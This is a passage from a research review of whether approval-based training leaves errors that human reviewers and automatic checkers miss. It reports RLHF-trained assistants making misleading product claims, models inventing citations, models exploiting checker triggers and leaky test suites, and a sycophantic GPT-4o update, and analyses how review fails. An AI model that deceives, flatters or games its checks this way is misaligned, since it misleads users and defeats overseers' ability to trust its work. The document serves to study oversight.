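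In each scenario, a customer wanted a product with a particular feature but could see only the prices, while the assistant had a list of features. The researchers varied whether the list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or omitted this information. An AI judge recorded what the assistant claimed. The researchers compared two small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. With Llama 3, false or unfounded claims that the product had the feature rose from 21 to 85 percent when the list omitted the information, and from 12 to 68 percent when the list showed that the product lacked the feature. The pattern was almost the same for Llama 2.

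One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, a fine filter for people with allergies. Before training, the assistant named the two models that had one. After training, it recommended a third, cheaper model that "may meet your requirement", though the list didn't give its filter type. It also praised the price and the bagless design. Most of this is true, and the harm comes from what the assistant left out.

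A customer who sees only prices cannot catch the error before giving a rating, so the detection probability is close to zero when it matters for training. These are ideal conditions for selecting errors that pass review, and the error rates rose as the theory predicts. It is unknown how a reviewer with access to the feature list would have done, but such a reviewer might have caught nearly all of these errors at a glance. Misleading but literally true statements became 58 points more common in the shop, but only 8 points more common across a wider set of advice scenarios.

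Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people for one study and 300 for another, both to test the AI judge. In the first study, ten people checked each case for four kinds of misleading language, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce. The AI judge matched the majority verdict in 70 to 90 percent of cases. The second group read the judge's reasoning before saying whether they agreed with it, which the paper acknowledges probably swayed them. The low agreement in the first group may mean that people don't reliably recognize this sort of language, or equally that the categories are vague. It can't be converted into a detection rate because the cases have no gold labels.

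### Fake citations

A citation to a work that doesn't exist is a good candidate for a selected error, because it looks as scholarly as a real one to a rater who doesn't look it up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registered his predictions and analysis before questioning the models. He used 900 questions about law, medicine and academic research. A third concerned well-known works, a third real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation.

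The study compared twelve published versions of openly available models from three families. Each family had a base model trained only to predict text and three later versions from successive stages of training. The study used database searches and an AI judge to identify fake citations. Among the later versions, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with at least one fake from 34 to 74 percent. Among base models, the share fell from 9 to 1 percent, partly because they seldom cite anything. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised the later versions' share only to about 45 percent.

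This looks like a model doing what raters reward, but two results count against selection as a simple explanation. Naboulsi reasoned that if models invent citations because raters fail to check them, training should raise the rate of invented citations most for obscure works, where real citations are hard to produce. The rate rose about as much for well-known works, and after he added three more models, the rise was, if anything, slightly smaller for obscure works.

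The other difficulty is that most of the increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, the stage where a model imitates example answers and is not rewarded for anyone's approval. The odds of a fake citation were 10 times the base model's after that stage and 17 times after the next stage, which trains on preferences between answers. The final stage did not raise the odds further. A model that learns from examples to answer in a scholarly style, without knowing enough scholarship, would show much of this pattern. Preference training may have added to it, but an experiment would have to vary the reward to show that.

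Naboulsi also built a deliberately naive judge, which looked at the number of citations and whether their format, authors and venues seemed plausible, but not at whether the works existed. It preferred the final version's answer to the base model's in 86 percent of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, it was indifferent in 856 of 904 pairs. Such a careless rater would therefore reward quantity, and a well-disguised fake would have little advantage over a clumsy one. This selection is too weak to support the argument, because it favours fakes in general without making each one harder to catch, so a reviewer who looks up the references would still find them.

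The measurements have some error. Naboulsi checked 150 citations by hand, with no second person to confirm his labels, and found that the scoring was right about 72 percent of the time after weighting. Calling every citation real would have been right 55 percent of the time. Of the 60 sampled citations the judge called fake, 12 were not fake, so the rates above may be somewhat too high.

One smaller experiment in the study may help explain why the detector failed in the programming task. Naboulsi trained a probe on true and false general statements and applied it to one model's citations, where it did no better than chance. A second probe, trained on real and fake citations from other questions, scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's internal activity therefore contained a usable signal that the first probe, trained on a different kind of falsehood, had missed.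 Wen and colleagues had not trained their detector on errors that had come through the same training as the wrong programs, so it may have missed a similar signal.

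## Training experiments with automatic checkers

The best evidence so far that training leaves errors people are less likely to catch comes from ten students judging programs. Studying people is slow and expensive, and people may judge the same program differently the next day. Researchers can avoid these problems by replacing the raters with an automatic checker. Developers already train many models with such checkers, in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker compares the model's answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and the result is the reward.

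Automatic checkers also miss errors. A test suite without an all-negative list will accept a function that wrongly returns zero for such a list. The suite will accept that function every time, so a researcher can count its misses by running a stricter suite on the same programs. The researcher can also train the same model twice, changing only the checker.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic checker errors. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is correct, as when a checker accepts one in five wrong answers at random. A systematic error depends on the content of the question or the output, as when a checker accepts any wrong answer that contains a particular word.

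Random errors and a checker that always accepts some wrong outputs and always rejects the others are the two extremes of the survivor formula. Random errors are missed by chance, so the variance V in detection probability is zero. With such a checker, every detection probability is 0 or 1, so V has its largest possible value, m(1 − m). The formula then gives a detection rate of zero among the survivors, because rerunning the same tests on programs that already passed them finds nothing.

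A model can't learn to trigger a random error, because no change to a wrong answer makes the checker more likely to accept it. But random errors weaken the training signal. If a checker accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of correct ones, the average reward is 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. The gap is 0.6 instead of 1, so the model still learns to give correct answers, but more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect checkers, describes an analysis by Rad and colleagues in which this gap sets the speed of learning. Learning stops when the gap is zero and reverses when it is negative.

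Some models can tolerate a lot of this noise. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that the survey covers, a Qwen model scored 72 percent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 76 percent with no reversals. But a Llama model's performance collapsed with 30 percent reversed, so the amount of noise isn't the only thing that matters.

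### Adding errors to a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They could check every answer exactly, so they could add errors to a perfect checker and still measure the models' true accuracy. Each main run had 500 steps, with 256 answers per step. The training algorithm compared four answers to the same sum and made the ones with higher rewards more probable.

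| Error added to the checker | Qwen, correct after training | OLMo, correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
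| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models answered about 21 and 16 percent of the sums correctly. Random checker errors mostly delayed their progress, although OLMo still ended well short of its best when the checker rejected half its correct answers. Systematic rejection did little harm because the models could switch to another format. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

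Accepting near misses did far more damage than accepting wrong answers at random. By about step 50, the detection rate of the checker that accepted near misses had fallen nearly to zero, and accuracy stopped improving because almost every answer, right or wrong, earned full reward. The checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random still caught the other half at the end of training, and the models trained with it were much more accurate.

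The two trigger words had different effects because models used them with different ways of calculating. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of an otherwise normal calculation. Models rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, so the reward also reinforced a bad way to do arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word triggers, which were phrases the checker rewarded. The result depended on how common the phrase was at the start and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. "Reason step by" appeared in 13 percent of the starting answers, and those answers tended to be worse. When the checker rewarded it, the model repeated its instructions over and over, and accuracy fell to 2 percent. Answers containing "Let me verify" were about as poor, but the phrase appeared in only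 6 percent of the starting answers. It disappeared during training, and accuracy reached 89 percent.

A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to what will happen during training. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that a checker accepted by allowing errors on only one side of the correct answer. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

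### Misses that happen only some of the time

Human reviewers rarely miss a kind of error every time, so it matters whether a model can still exploit errors that reviewers miss only sometimes. Egashira and colleagues tested this by making the triggers unreliable. When the trigger "python" got a wrong answer rewarded 80 percent of the time, training slowed considerably but accuracy no longer collapsed. At 50 percent, the models didn't exploit the trigger, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. Presumably, a trigger that works half the time earns less reward than correct arithmetic once a model can do most of the sums, but it might still be the model's best option on a task it can't learn.

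Another experiment used the perfect checker on every tenth step and the faulty one on the rest. This largely restored accuracy where it had stopped improving, except in the "python" case, which needed the perfect checker on every second step. The models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Occasional thorough checks can therefore make a model more accurate while the faulty checker still approves nearly all of its remaining errors.

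The same patterns appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters. But Egashira and colleagues designed the checkers' errors themselves, and human review has no close counterpart to a single word that makes any answer acceptable. Their experiments show that a model can learn during training to exploit a checker's systematic errors, but not how often ordinary checkers make errors that are so easy to exploit.

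### The same training with a weak and a strict test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the errors missed by a test suite that developers use. The suite comes with MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, and has about three tests per task, while a later extension, MBPP+, adds about 105 more. Zhang trained one copy of a model with the original tests as the reward and another with only the added tests. Both copies trained on the same 250 tasks, with the same settings and number of steps.

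Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, for 400 steps with each suite, repeating the experiment with five random seeds. Zhang then did the same with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs from each model for each task. A task's "leakiness" was the share of programs that failed the strict suite among those that passed the weak one.

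Zhang labels each finding confirmatory if the prediction and analysis were on record before the relevant data existed, and exploratory if the analysis came afterwards. The labels matter because anyone who searches a large set of results will find some striking patterns by chance.

### The confirmatory results

Leakiness before training predicted on which tasks wrong programs would earn reward during training. The rank correlation was 0.80 for the Qwen model, 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama. The Qwen correlation hardly changed after Zhang adjusted for difficulty. On the tasks that had looked leaky, 46 percent of the Qwen programs that earned reward failed the strict suite, compared with 2 percent on the other tasks.

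These programs did not become a larger share of the rewarded ones. In the Qwen runs, their share was 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference well within random variation.

Training on the weak suite also did little measurable harm to the model's ability. On tasks not used in training, the Qwen model trained with the strict suite had a pass rate 0.20 percentage points higher than the one trained with the weak suite. The upper confidence limit for this difference was 0.75 points, half the largest difference that Zhang had decided in advance to count as harmless. Five seeds are too few to reliably detect a true difference smaller than 1.5 points.

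Since 400 steps might have been too few for exploitation to develop, Zhang registered a second experiment with new 800-step runs for DeepSeek and Llama. It grouped programs into sets of eight for the same task and measured the share of groups in which every program that passed the weak suite was wrong. That share did not grow for either model. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong evidence against growth over this period, but the Llama runs had a roughly 63 percent chance of missing a rise of about four points.

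### The exploratory results

A program that fails the strict suite isn't necessarily wrong, because the strict suite has bugs too. One task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. For "Aaa" the correct answer is 1, but the strict suite's expected answer is 0, because a faulty program generated the expected answers. A correct solution fails 48 of that task's 102 added tests.

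Zhang therefore used written rules for each task to examine all 2,821 Qwen programs that earned reward from the weak suite but failed the strict one. Zhang verified about 48 percent as wrong (confidence interval 36 to 61 percent). An earlier version of the rules gave 69 percent, and the figure fell as Zhang found more defects in the strict suite. The verified share was 45 percent for DeepSeek and 63 percent for Llama, the model Zhang had audited least. Zhang is the paper's only author and made every ruling on individual tasks, while language models ran the analyses and drafted the text, so an independent check of the labels would be useful.

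To test whether training had created the errors, Zhang took 11 tasks on which the weak suite kept rewarding the same wrong behaviour and sampled new programs from the three models as they were before this training. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the samples that passed the weak suite but failed the strict one as it was after training. Pooling the samples from all three models instead of averaging the models' rates lowered the count to 7.

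On the task with the most such programs, the 55 that Zhang verified as wrong were all different, and a search found no signs of deliberate cheating, such as code written to recognize the tests. Zhang concludes that the weak test suite selected errors the models already made, and that the models weren't learning to exploit its gaps.

The weak suite gave these errors the same reward as correct programs, but training could still favour the errors by accident. In the Qwen runs, in 12 percent of the groups with at least one program that passed the weak suite, every program that passed it failed the strict suite, so training reinforced only wrong programs in those groups.

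### A constant share and a falling detection rate

Zhang found that errors the checker missed did not become more common among the rewarded programs. This result is compatible with the argument from selection, which is about the share of wrong programs that the checker catches. That share can fall while Zhang's measure stays constant.

Across all the Qwen training with the weak suite, roughly 50 of every 100 programs passed both suites, 9 passed only the weak one, and 41 failed the weak one. If we treat the strict suite as correct, the weak suite caught about 41 of 50 wrong programs, or 82 percent. If further training cut the failing programs from 41 to 20, the correct and wrong programs that pass would grow in proportion, to about 68 and 12, because they all earn the same reward. Wrong programs would still be 15 percent of those rewarded, but the weak suite would catch only 20 of 32 wrong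 programs, or about 62 percent.

The reweighting formula therefore predicts a constant share of errors among rewarded programs when a fixed checker cannot tell some errors from correct work. In the real experiment, the Qwen model's pass rate on new MBPP tasks rose by only 2 to 3 points, so any fall in the detection rate was probably small. The small rise also makes the experiment a weak test of what stronger training would do.

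Zhang's reading supports a modest version of the argument's fourth step, in which the remaining errors can become harder to catch without the model inventing new ones. If that is generally true, the starting model's outputs already contain the errors that will matter, and researchers can find them before training by looking for those the checker misses.

### Stronger models make less obvious errors

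Errors can also become harder to catch without training against the checker. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. The set included 2,347 mathematics problems, as well as questions testing knowledge and verbal reasoning.

The better a model was at solving problems, the less often the judges rejected its wrong solutions. In mathematics, one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. Harder problems didn't make wrong solutions consistently harder to reject, so problem difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop.

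The likely reason is that weaker models make visible slips, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and reason consistently from it. Wen and colleagues saw a similar change when training made their reading model argue for the same option throughout. But Zhou and colleagues compared different models, none of which had been trained against these judges. General ability can therefore make errors less obvious even when nobody has selected them for approval. A detection rate measured on a weak model's natural errors may overstate the rate for a stronger model's.

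Zhang reports a similar pattern in an exploratory study of two stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro. Zhang scored how well each told wrong programs from correct ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.89 and 0.79 on programs by the small Qwen model, but between 0.59 and 0.64 on their own and each other's programs. A third judge, GPT-5.6, also did worse on the stronger models' programs, but it had seen parts of Zhang's files and judged all of those programs in a single session.

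The drop appeared with every judge, so it doesn't seem to come from models judging their own programs more leniently. But the sets of programs differed in other ways, and some of the stronger models' "errors" may have been correct programs that a faulty strict test rejected and that no judge could be expected to flag.

### When exploitation grows

In other experiments, models did exploit their checkers more as training continued. Some of the clearest cases in Gupta and Joshi's survey involve AI judges with crude weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues used a judge that tended to accept answers that opened like an explanation, and 94 percent of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". When Li and colleagues trained against a judge that could only accept or reject, five of their ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

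A person would reject those outputs at once, so they are weak evidence about human oversight. Mahmoud and colleagues' study of medical answers is more relevant. An AI judge marked each answer against a list of criteria, and the researchers examined the criteria on which answers gained credit as training went on. The mistaken share of this new credit rose from 39 to 65 percent with a weak judge, but there was no such rise with a strong judge.

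Training against one AI judge can also produce outputs that fool another. Liu and colleagues trained models against AI judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, and used a separate "gold" judge to measure the outputs' true quality. According to Gupta and Joshi, the trained models' outputs fooled the gold judge too, even though it had not supplied the reward.

Exploitation can take many training steps to appear. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave judges eight deliberate biases, and models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. A run of 400 steps would have been too short to show the slowest. Zhang's longer runs cover that range, but they used the same short tasks and small models. Zhang also cites Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, who studied longer programming tasks and found that the gap between passing the visible checks and doing the job properly widened by 28 points for each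 tenfold increase in code size.

Gupta and Joshi place Zhang's weak suite among checkers whose errors a model cannot exploit. That is a little misleading, since about 15 percent of the rewarded programs in the Qwen runs failed the strict suite. A better explanation for why that share didn't grow may be that each gap in the weak suite affected only one task. Mishandling an edge case in one task doesn't help a model get rewarded on the next, whereas an opening phrase that sways a judge works on almost any question.

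All these comparisons come from a narrow set of models. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### From test suites to people

Experiments with fixed test suites can establish how selection works, because researchers know exactly which errors the suite misses and can measure everything else. These experiments do not establish how large the effect is for human reviewers. A suite misses the same program every time, while people's misses are partly chance, and the experiment with the unreliable trigger suggests that a miss has to be fairly consistent before a model will rely on it. People can also become suspicious and look harder, which a fixed suite cannot do.

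In one respect, though, people are easier to exploit than test suites. A test suite checks only the program's outputs, so confident comments and tangled logic don't affect the result. Both may sway a person, and the same persuasive presentation works across many tasks, like the opening phrase that fooled the AI judge. Zhang's experiment couldn't reward such presentation, so its flat trend can't rule out an upward trend when people do the checking.

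## Records from deployed systems

Companies that run AI systems keep records of ratings, approvals, complaints and withdrawals, which come from ordinary work rather than experiments. But these records include only the errors that somebody noticed, so they can look the same whether reviewers are catching fewer errors than before or just as many.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

Human raters had marked many answers in ChatGPT's training data as flawless. McAleese and colleagues ran a version of CriticGPT, trained mostly on inserted bugs, on a large share of these answers, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism. In 24 percent of those cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise, second raters who saw no criticisms marked down only 6 percent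 of "flawless" answers to a similar degree.

The two percentages describe different sets of answers, so they don't show that unaided raters miss three quarters of the problems. The 24 percent covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6 percent appears to cover "flawless" answers in general. If the critic flagged a quarter of the answers, 24 percent of that quarter is 6 percent of the whole, and the two exercises found equally many problems. If it flagged more than a quarter, the critic helped, and if it flagged fewer, the unaided raters found more.

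The criticism may also have changed the contractors' verdicts, either by pointing them to a real problem they would have overlooked or by leading them to accept one that wasn't there. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic invents some bugs and that these can mislead people. Without a gold label, the two effects could not be separated.

The 6 percent is also hard to interpret alone. If the second raters caught half of the seriously flawed answers, about 12 percent of the "flawless" answers were seriously flawed, and if they caught one in ten, about 60 percent were. The second raters may have shared the first raters' blind spots, in which case training could have made errors of those kinds more common. Alternatively, nearly all the answers may have been good, and the 6 percent may reflect chance misses and differences in taste. Nobody checked answers from before RLHF in the same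 way, so even an exact count of missed errors wouldn't show that training had increased them.

Some training data labelled as perfect work contained substantial problems. Giving raters a critic might reduce the number of these problems, but McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce consistent biases, which a model could then learn from.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began rolling the update back. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

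Before OpenAI released the update, it did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Their approval was weak evidence, because training had already rewarded the model for pleasing people like them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who were judging more than whether they enjoyed an answer, said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction.

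Selection may explain this. Users tend to approve of agreeable answers, so training on their approval would have made those answers more common, and a second group of users then approved them too. But detection rates may not have fallen. Some testers noticed something odd before release, but OpenAI overruled them, and it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. OpenAI also calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including one to the model's memory of past conversations, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward.

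By the second day after the full release, the company could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. Flattery may be easier to recognize across thousands of conversations than in one, where a warm answer can look harmless. A planted-error trial that shows reviewers one answer at a time would be a poor way to measure how well they catch flattery.

Paid raters also have blind spots, but the April update is not good evidence of how large they are. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term user feedback. In their ICLR Blogposts article, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that optimizing for user feedback has led deployed models to mislead people, but distinguish this from standard RLHF, which uses paid annotators. Users rate answers to their own questions, often immediately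 and with a stake in hearing good news, whereas paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions and can be told to check facts or mark down flattery.

### Twice as many changes, less human review

People also check AI output when they review a colleague's code, and the records of these reviews are much larger. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. Pull requests are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the program. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI.

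| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

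A flat reversal rate could mean that AI-written changes were as good as the changes people used to write, with AI reviewers catching what human reviewers no longer looked for. It could also mean that faults rose while detection fell, because a team reverses a change only after somebody notices that it is faulty. The reversal rate is the share of changes that are faulty multiplied by the chance that somebody notices and reverses a faulty change. If 10 percent of changes are faulty and the team reverses one in five of those, the rate is 2 percent. If 20 percent are faulty and the team reverses one in ten of those, the rate is still 2 percent.

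He and colleagues estimate that AI use multiplied bug-fix pull requests per developer by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests of all kinds. The larger increase in bug fixes gives some reason for concern, but the researchers can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. A team that used better tools to fix old bugs faster would produce the same figure.

Human detection could also have fallen without the errors becoming harder to find. The share of changes that received a review with a written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. If only those reviews catch faults, and they catch 30 percent of the faulty changes they cover, the share of all faulty changes that human reviewers caught would have fallen from about 12 to 6 percent. This estimate is rough because a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave no comment. But in a planted-error trial somebody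 reviews every piece of work, so the trial's detection rate can overstate detection at a company where nobody reads a third of the changes, even if training has not selected for errors that pass review.

### Bugs people fix and bugs agents find

AI reviewers can make up for the missing human ones only if they catch the same errors. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025 and identified 2,457 existing bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then had AI agents search the old code and compared the agents' reports with the list of bugs.

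The best agent found 20.8 percent of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. For every agent, at least nine in ten reports matched none of these bugs, but a panel of AI judges confirmed 84 percent of a sample of the unmatched reports as real bugs. In one check, the researchers graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 93 percent of those that both could decide.

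These projects therefore contained many real bugs that their maintainers had not fixed, perhaps because no one had noticed them. Years of review and use remove the bugs that people notice and leave the ones they overlook, as the survivor formula predicts. Wrong arithmetic and comparisons, which can produce slightly wrong results without any visible failure, made up 18.5 percent of the agents' findings and 9.9 percent of the maintainers' fixes.

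But maintainers may have known about some of these bugs and given other work priority, or the bugs may affect inputs that nobody uses. Paina and colleagues argue that if maintainers had only lacked time, the unfixed bugs would be of the same types as the fixed ones. Since the types differ, they conclude that the fixes reflect maintainers' priorities. The difference is evidence against a simple backlog, but it could also arise if maintainers tended to miss certain types of bugs. Neither explanation requires RLHF, since the bugs were already in the code at the start of 2025 and most were probably natural errors by human programmers.

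The list of fixed bugs also contains mistakes. The researchers checked 100 entries by hand and rejected 12. An AI reviewer checked the same sample, and its rejections overlapped with theirs only slightly more than expected by chance. Still, the list has too few mistakes to explain why the best agent missed nearly four fifths of the entries.

The differences between what humans and AI find are a practical problem for a company that replaces human reviewers with AI. The bugs that maintainers found were more than twice as likely as those the agents found to appear only in a particular environment, and about five times as likely to require someone to look at the output, as with a badly drawn chart. An agent that mostly reads code will tend to miss these bugs. In the railway data, code readers and testers differed in a similar way in what they found.

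Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests. Paina and colleagues ran one model nine times and compared its findings with those of other models. The other models found 87 percent of the listed bugs that all nine runs had found, but only 5 percent of those that no run had found. If the first model had found bugs at random within each type, both shares would have been between 12 and 17 percent. AI reviewers thus repeatedly miss some of the same bugs, and code that has passed one reviewer is likely to contain errors that the next will also miss.

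### Tests that accept a wrong fix

Developers also use tests to decide which AI-written fixes to reward in training. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write incorrect fixes that would pass a task's tests. The often-quoted success rates of 28.5 and 25 percent come from the first version of the audit, which reported success on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software faults, and on 4 of 16 from R2E-Gym, a training collection.

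Rajan later corrected the first figure. On three of the 14 tasks, the only "wrong" fix that passed was the official solution, so the rate fell to 22.4 percent. That figure is hard to recheck because the R2E-Gym files no longer exist. A stronger model that could see part of the official solution defeated the tests on 28 of the 49 tasks. Without that help, the same model's rate was 32 percent, so the result depends heavily on the attacker. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a similar rate on a much larger set, where a plausible wrong fix earned full reward on 5,351 of 17,861 training tasks.

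An attack shows what the tests would accept, which may differ from what models submit, so Rajan also examined fixes that had already passed their tests in two public sets of training data. AI judges identified 324 wrong fixes among 5,016 attempts in one set and 9 among 384 in the other. No person labelled these cases, and Rajan regards the counts as minimums.

Models also passed the 28 vulnerable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Training might have taught them to write the wrong fixes that weak tests accept, which would mean the tests now catch a smaller share of wrong fixes than they once did. Alternatively, tasks with weak tests may just be easier to pass with a correct fix. Rajan found that this second explanation accounts for most of the gap. The attacking model could write a passing fix for only 32 tasks, including all 28 vulnerable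 ones. Once Rajan allowed for that, one run's results looked no different from those for a random choice of tasks. Combining three runs gave modest evidence that weak tests also contribute to the gap.

A benchmark's tests can also be weak without getting weaker over time. In Zhang's experiment with a weak test suite, training mostly rewarded errors that the model already made. A single audit of the tests can't distinguish these cases. That would require comparing the wrong fixes that models produce for the same tasks before and after training.

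The number of wrong fixes also depends on the standard used to judge them, so test suites could look nearly perfect or very poor. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan tested 1,344 passing fixes from leading models. Of these, 542 (40 percent) behaved differently from the official solution on a requirement in the instructions. After checks by two AI judges and a stricter review, only 12 (0.9 percent of the 1,344) remained as confirmed errors. Rajan notes that a separate audit, *TestJack* (2026), rejected 43.5 percent of passing attempts on DeepSWE, though it used different models, different attempts and a different rule.

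### Proofs that only experts can check

AI systems have begun to produce many mathematical proofs, some of which most people cannot check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes mathematicians still working through them weeks later, and criticizes the company for neither checking every paper nor translating every proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites a Retraction Watch report of 8 October that OpenAI had withdrawn some of the manuscripts.

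The withdrawals don't measure how well experts detect errors, because OpenAI could have withdrawn a paper for reasons other than a wrong proof, such as the result already being known. If errors remain for months, they may be subtle ones that fluent writing helps to hide. Or the few people qualified to check a paper may not have opened it yet, much as the software company's reviewers couldn't keep up with their colleagues' output.

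In 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a group of mathematicians including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers checked the proof and simplified it. Their review is good evidence for the result, but it can't count towards a detection rate because a correct proof contains no error to catch.

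Expert work can contain many errors even when nobody has optimized it for approval. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review by the research organization Epoch AI of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch found errors in 42 percent of the 350 problems, revised 135 and removed 12. A similar error rate in the OpenAI manuscripts would be serious for anyone relying on them, but it would not by itself show that training had selected errors that mathematicians miss.

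## When a planted-error rate is an upper bound, and how to test it

Company records can't show whether reviewers are catching a smaller share of errors. A controlled trial could, but the answer depends on what the planted-error rate is supposed to limit. Suppose raters catch 33 percent of planted errors. Someone who calls that figure a ceiling on human oversight could mean any of these:

- The same raters, working unaided, will catch at most 33 percent of the errors in the trained model's output (the same-rater bound).
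- People will catch at most 33 percent of those errors even with more time, testing tools or an AI critic (the assisted-review bound).
- At least 67 percent of wrong outputs will get through, which puts a floor under the amount of wrong work that people approve (the undetected-error floor).

The same-rater bound is the conclusion of the five-step argument, and it can be true even when the assisted-review bound is false. In the worked example with three kinds of error, training on approval lowered the detection rate from 33 to 18 percent. A tool that caught half of what the raters missed would raise it to 59 percent, above the original 33.

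Calculating the floor on undetected errors also requires the model's current error rate. In the same example, 40 percent of outputs were wrong before training and 24 percent after. If at least two thirds of wrong outputs pass review, the floor is 27 percent of all outputs using the old error rate and 16 percent using the new one. Undetected errors actually made up 20 percent of outputs after training, so only the floor calculated from the new rate holds.

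All three claims depend on four conditions. The planted errors must be about as easy to find as the starting model's own errors, or easier. Raters must work equally hard on both and report what they find in the same way. Their misses must persist, and the reward must reflect them. Raters must not learn to catch the errors that training favours.

### Planted errors that are too well hidden

The first condition can fail when people plant errors that are hard to find. CriticGPT's contractors planted bugs that other contractors missed more often than they missed bugs that raters had already caught. An experimenter who tries hard enough could probably push the detection rate for planted errors below the rate for errors in any model's output.

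A planted rate modestly below the rate for the starting model's errors is still an upper bound if selection is strong. Suppose raters catch 33 percent of the starting model's errors but only 25 percent of the planted ones. In the worked example, raters catch 18 percent of errors after strong training, so the bound would hold, and 29 percent after weak training, so it would fail. Giving the same raters both sets of errors would show which case applies.

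The two sets should be equally severe. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge that rates teaching videos, experts caught 29 percent of planted errors that were two points off, 41 percent that were three points off and 55 percent that were four points off. An experimenter who planted only the largest errors would therefore report almost twice the detection rate of one who planted only the smallest. The experimenter should match the sets only on severity, because also matching them on how hard the errors are to find would remove the difference the trial is meant to measure.

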